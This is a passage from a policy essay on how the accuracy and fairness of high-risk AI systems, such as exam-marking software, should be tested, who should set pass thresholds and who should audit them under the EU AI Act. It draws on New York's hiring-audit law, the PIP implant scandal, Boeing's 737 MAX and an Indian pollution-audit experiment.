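The essays also have to be independent. If the software tends to make similar errors on essays from the same school, a sample of 3,000 essays from 60 schools may be much less informative than it seems. With a correlation of just 0.05 between errors in the same school, the sample is about as informative as 870 independent essays.

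These numbers make it risky to accept "no significant difference" as a pass. A provider that tests 50 students from each group will rarely find a significant difference, so the rule rewards small tests. It would be better to require the provider to show that the gap is below a stated limit, because a provider that tests too few essays would then fail. If both groups truly have an error rate of 10%, a provider that tests about 2,780 essays from each has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that one group's rate is less than two percentage points above the other's.

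### Value judgements in a measurement

A provider can use statistics to work out how precisely it has measured something, but not whether it has measured the right thing. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that measuring this always involves judgements about which harms matter. They examine the choice of metric, how metrics are combined, the test data and the threshold.

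Choosing a metric means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Suppose program A wrongly fails 1% of students and wrongly passes 3%, while program B wrongly fails 2.5% and wrongly passes 1%. B makes fewer errors in total, but A is better if a wrong fail is twice as harmful as a wrong pass. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that weighting errors is itself debatable, because it assumes people can compare such different harms on one scale.

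Combining metrics into one score can hide the choice between missing faults and raising false alarms. Two common measures are recall, the share of real faults that a monitor detects, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Suppose a plant has ten faults. One monitor catches nine and raises 90 false alarms, while another catches six and raises six false alarms. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, is 0.17 for the first monitor and 0.55 for the second. An operator who looked only at F1 would choose the second, which misses four faults instead of one. That might be right if staff would ignore a monitor with so many false alarms, but someone should make that decision openly. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore suggest that providers report each metric separately.

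A test can miss errors that affect people who are poorly represented in its data. A provider can match its test set to the population by sex and by ethnicity and still include very few girls from a particular minority, so it could miss a problem that affects only them. How the provider splits the data into training and test sets also matters. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss skin-cancer software, where it may be better to keep all of one patient's images in the same set. Similarly, if a New Zealand student writes two texts and one is in the training data and the other in the test data, software tested on student writing may look better than it would with new students.

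### Compared with what?

A pass threshold needs a justification, and the most natural one is that the software does at least as well as a person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether that means an average person or the best one. Suppose examiners wrongly fail 3% of students on average, the best examiner 1%, and the software 2%. The software does better than the average examiner, but a student who would have had the best examiner is now more likely to be wrongly failed.

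The standard for a pass also depends on how the software is used. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, software that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than dermatologists, but a lower standard may be enough if it only supplements visits to a family doctor. An essay marker that decides results alone should likewise meet a higher standard than one that only selects scripts for a second look. The fairest comparison is between the software and the whole existing marking process, including any second marking, rather than a single examiner.

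A requirement that new software be no worse than the system it replaces can be ambiguous. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of a new alarm system that misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Its effect on safety depends on how the operators respond. Repeated comparisons can also let standards slip. If an exam board allows each new version of its marking software an error rate up to half a percentage point higher than the last, five updates could raise the rate from 2% to 4.5%.

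A fixed limit prevents this gradual decline and works even when there is no earlier system. However, it can keep out imperfect software that is still better than current practice. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini made this point about surgery, where people make enough mistakes that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk.

For a school-leaving exam, it makes most sense to combine a fixed limit with a comparison to existing marking. The board could set a maximum rate at which software may wrongly fail students, and also require the software to do at least as well as the existing marking for every large group of students. For a reactor, a fixed limit derived from the plant's tolerable risk should come first, because an old protection system may have a good record only because nobody has needed it.

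### Who should set the pass mark

Under the AI Act, the provider sets the thresholds. It knows the software best but also profits from a low pass mark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the planned European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, to help mainly with procedure, such as how to select and document metrics. They doubt that any standard will settle how much error is acceptable, because uses vary so much and standards bodies usually avoid moral questions. The decision would then stay with providers until an authority or a court disagreed.

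An exam board or its regulator is better placed than the provider to set limits on wrong fails and wrong passes, because it is responsible for every student's result and does not sell the software. It could ask students and teachers how they weigh one error against the other, and publish the limits before any company runs a test. The provider's statisticians would then work out how many exam scripts the test needs. Nuclear regulators that set only a risk limit, as Britain's mostly does, already divide the work this way.

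Sometimes no feasible test can show that a system meets the limit. A developer may then be tempted to claim more than the evidence supports, and a regulator to accept extensive documentation of good practice instead. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested that it would be more honest to openly set a less demanding requirement, at least for a system's first years in use, and to treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

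## Who should carry out the tests

A provider that sets its own pass mark can also choose which cases to test and which results to report. An outside tester would have less reason to choose those that favour the system, but might know less about the system or have its own reasons to be lenient.

| Tester | Knowledge | Access | Incentives | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | Knows the design, but not every place of use | Everything | Wants to sell, but may be liable for harm | Usually has the staff and equipment |
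| **Deployer** | Knows its students or its plant | Its own cases and the system's outputs | Wants a system that works, but also the savings it promised | Good at a large exam board, poor at a small college |
| **Paid independent body** | Knows testing methods and similar systems | Whatever the client or the law allows | Wants the client's next contract | Few specialists |
| **Public authority** | Knows the law and perhaps the sector | Can demand evidence | Has nothing to sell, but may be under pressure to promote the industry | Depends on its budget |

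Suppliers, operators, outside assessors and regulators can share the work. At a British nuclear plant, the supplier tests the equipment, the operator arranges outside checks, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under the AI Act, a company that sells essay-marking software does its own testing and checking, and decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

### Why the EU lets providers assess exam software

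*Recital 125* of the AI Act gives the EU's reasons for limiting outside assessment of high-risk systems. It accepts that such assessment is important because the systems are complex and risky, but limits it "at least in an initial phase", citing the current experience of professional certifiers and the different nature of the risks. Certifiers have long assessed products such as lifts and medical devices, so the EU can add AI to their work, but few of them have ever judged whether an exam mark is fair.

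The main exception outside regulated products is biometrics, probably because the EU considers these systems especially intrusive.

The certifiers' inexperience is a good reason not to require outside assessment of exam software immediately, but it doesn't show that providers are the best assessors. The inexperience could also last, because certifiers have little reason to learn about exam software while the law gives them no work in it. According to the European Union, designations of notified bodies for Annex III systems currently cover only biometrics, so an essay-marking company couldn't get a notified body's certificate under the Act. It could hire a private auditor, but the audit would have no special legal status.

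A public authority doesn't fill the gap before release either, as Ahern points out.

### The supply of notified bodies

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by early December 2026, but preparations started slowly. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their AI authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some were also late in appointing the authorities that approve assessors of AI in medical devices.

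The European Union wants the bodies that already certify regulated products to assess the AI in them as well. The Digital Omnibus allows this if authorities have already checked that the bodies meet conditions such as independence and competence. The bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that works under several product laws needs to apply only once.

This temporary power could expire before the AI duties for products start in August 2028. A recital in the Omnibus describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would leave a gap of about six months. The article itself only sets a deadline for applications and doesn't explain what happens to a body that is still waiting for a decision. If that body's power lapsed, manufacturers could lose their assessor when they need one.

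The EU tightened its medical device law in 2017, but notified bodies couldn't process all the applications in time, so in 2023 it gave many older devices more time to comply, in some cases until the end of 2028. If the EU now required outside assessment for every Annex III system, it would risk the same bottleneck with less experienced assessors.

These assessors would also lack common criteria. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that the main draft standards on risk, accuracy, data, bias and cybersecurity had not yet reached public consultation. Until these standards are finished, two competent bodies could examine the same system and reach different verdicts.

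### The Commission's role before release

The Omnibus makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing some systems before release. The office supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by the system's provider or a company in the same group. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If one of these systems is high-risk and needs an outside assessment, the Commission must assign the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly, but the Commission can take the work away if the body does it badly.

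The provider therefore apparently no longer chooses its own assessor, which should make the assessor less eager to please. But the rule will cover few systems, mainly in biometrics, because the AI Office's remit leaves out most AI in regulated products and most other high-risk uses don't need an outside assessment. If the developer of a large language model sold an essay-marking tool based on it, the AI Office would supervise the product, but the developer would still carry out the assessment itself before release.

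### New York City's audits of hiring software

The best evidence on paid independent testing of AI comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer hires an independent auditor and publishes a summary of the results.

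The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and ethnic group. If the software advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

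For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about hiring software. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt because it didn't influence hiring enough. Because the law leaves that decision to the employer, outsiders can't count how many employers fail to comply.

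Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, but employers may have withheld worse results. Several auditors mentioned clients who had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer might reasonably fear that a published ratio of 0.7 would be used against it in court.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks much higher than nine in 386, partly because each audit contains many ratios and counts if even one is low. The later study also covered many more audits.

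Gerchick and colleagues also found serious problems with the data. Some auditors used invented applicants because they had too few real ones, and at least one audit assigned those applicants scores from a random-number generator. Such an audit cannot measure how the software treats real people. Other audits combined data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that published the audit.

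In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Suppose software advances 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If the software also rejected 50 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.6. Under similarly extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% under the assumption that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

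### How the auditors worked

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the New York law. Vendors of hiring software often didn't want to share data, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes prevented auditors from getting what they needed. The law put duties on employers but not on vendors, so auditors couldn't insist that vendors cooperate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also didn't specify how auditors should access the software or what evidence they should collect.

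One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data that would give "stellar results". The auditor said they would never do this, but nothing in the rules made it difficult. Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

Many of the auditors already had a business relationship with the companies they audited. Some also sold advice on AI, which two of them described as more lucrative than the audits. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but New York's AI auditors faced no such rule. Another department of the employer's organisation carried out some early audits, an arrangement close to the internal review that US federal agencies use.

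The interviews show that the auditors had reasons to be lenient with their clients and opportunities to act on them, but not whether, or how often, they did. One auditor that gave verdicts had apparently never published a fail, but clients that failed might have kept their audits private.

### What the public authorities found

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, and the New York State comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same audits. The department had not asked the city's technology office for help.

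The department relied on complaints to find other breaches, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. According to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished, the department also struggled to identify breaches when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Neither public body had a product to sell, but they got very different results from the same documents. Independence didn't help the department much without the right expertise and procedures.

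The New York evidence applies to AI directly, but it is a poor guide to what a stricter system of independent testing could achieve. The city let employers decide whether the law applied to them and gave auditors no right to data from vendors, whereas a notified body under the AI Act can demand further tests and withhold a certificate. Even so, New York's experience is a strong argument against requiring "an independent audit" and leaving the details to the parties.

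### Certified breast implants

Notified bodies have stronger powers than New York's auditors, but they can still miss serious faults. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. In a 2017 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice recorded that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

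French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time about 300,000 or more women had PIP implants. The court ruled that EU law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or examine devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. The EU now requires unannounced inspections of device manufacturers.

A provider of essay-marking software could commit a similar fraud by submitting one version for assessment and selling another. If the software runs on the customer's computers, an assessor can easily catch this by comparing the digital fingerprints of the installed and certified versions. If it runs on the provider's servers, the assessor could open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the tests without warning. The PIP case is less informative about honest mistakes, which are probably more common, and it doesn't show how often notified bodies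 fail.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The American aviation regulator lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

Years earlier, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had found the result "catastrophic", according to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator knew about this, but nobody told the regulator. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences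 of reporting it.

An AI provider can run a good test and then withhold the result. An exam-software company, for example, might find a bias against second-language writers, decide that the test was unrepresentative, and leave the result out of the file. It would have even less supervision than Boeing, since no authority takes part in its assessment. Requiring companies to register important tests in advance and report every result would make it harder to hide unfavourable findings.

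Regulators have delegated certification for decades, and flying has become very safe, so the crashes don't show that delegation is always a mistake. A regulator that did all the work itself would need many more engineers and might still miss faults. The crashes are a better argument for protecting the employees who do the tests and giving them a direct way to contact the regulator.

### The case for an independent tester

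An independent tester may choose cases that a provider wouldn't think of, or wouldn't want to try. It may also define a correct answer differently, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. And it may be stricter than Autischer and colleagues, who passed their own system despite its poor results for people over 70.

The strongest objection is that an auditor is hardly independent if the company chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. *Null Compliance* cites an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues. The state required factories to have their pollution audited, and each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

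The researchers changed the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

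The experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives matter, but it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the other changes. AI may also be harder to audit than a chimney, for which repeat readings should be similar, because two people auditing the same AI essay marker may disagree about what a correct mark is. Repeat checks would work best if the auditors had to use the same scripts and metrics.

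### Four possible remedies

Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence before they could work. This would help in New York, where auditors disagreed about who counted as an auditor. But accreditation can't be enough, because TÜV Rheinland was an officially designated body. Someone also has to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests and withdraw accreditation from those who miss too much. The AI Act already bars notified bodies from consultancy that could compromise their independence.

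Assigning auditors at random would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient one. But this requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 across all the New York audits. A rare kind of system might have only one or two, so random assignment would change little. A central fund could still pay them, so that they wouldn't lose a client by giving a bad verdict.

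**Public test laboratories** seem especially suitable for exam-marking systems, because many providers sell systems for similar tasks. If ten companies shared one set of 3,000 double-marked scripts, each would pay €1,800 of the €18,000 marking cost. The laboratory would have to keep the scripts secret and run the software on its own computers, or replace the scripts after each test. A public laboratory would be less useful for reactors, because each test has to match a particular plant's sensors and possible faults.

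Guaranteed access for auditors would have solved one of the main problems in New York. A law could guarantee that auditors can always submit new scripts to the exact version on sale, which is enough to measure accuracy. It could also let them inspect the model's internals when a test reveals a problem, and penalize auditors who leak trade secrets.

For a school-leaving exam, a sensible arrangement might combine several testers. The provider would test the software thoroughly during development, a public laboratory would run a final test on secret scripts, and the exam board would check the software with its own students. The regulator would set the software's pass mark and could block its release. This would cost more than self-assessment, but the laboratory's part could be quick because it would repeat only the most important measurements.

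### What evidence would decide

New York's audits don't show whether another tester would have done better, because nobody compared testers on the same software. Researchers could do this by planting a known fault, such as a bias against second-language writers, in copies of several systems. They would mix these with copies without the fault and assign them all at random to the providers' own test teams, auditors chosen by the providers, auditors paid from a central fund, and a public laboratory. The most important result would be how many faulty copies each type of tester passed, but researchers should also record how many fault-free copies each rejected, and the cost and delay.

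If one type of tester wrongly passed 20% of the faulty systems and another 5%, researchers would need about 73 faulty systems for each type of tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There probably aren't that many separate essay-marking systems, so the study would have to use several versions of each or include other kinds of software. It would also have to give the providers' teams a stake in the result, because they might be unusually honest if no sale depended on it.

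The EU could collect simpler evidence once the duties for Annex III systems start. Market surveillance authorities could retest a random sample of the systems that providers had assessed themselves. They would use new test cases and the providers' own thresholds. If nearly all the systems passed, the cost of a notified body for every system would be hard to justify. If a third failed, the Commission would have good reason to extend outside assessment, starting with the uses where the failures did most harm.
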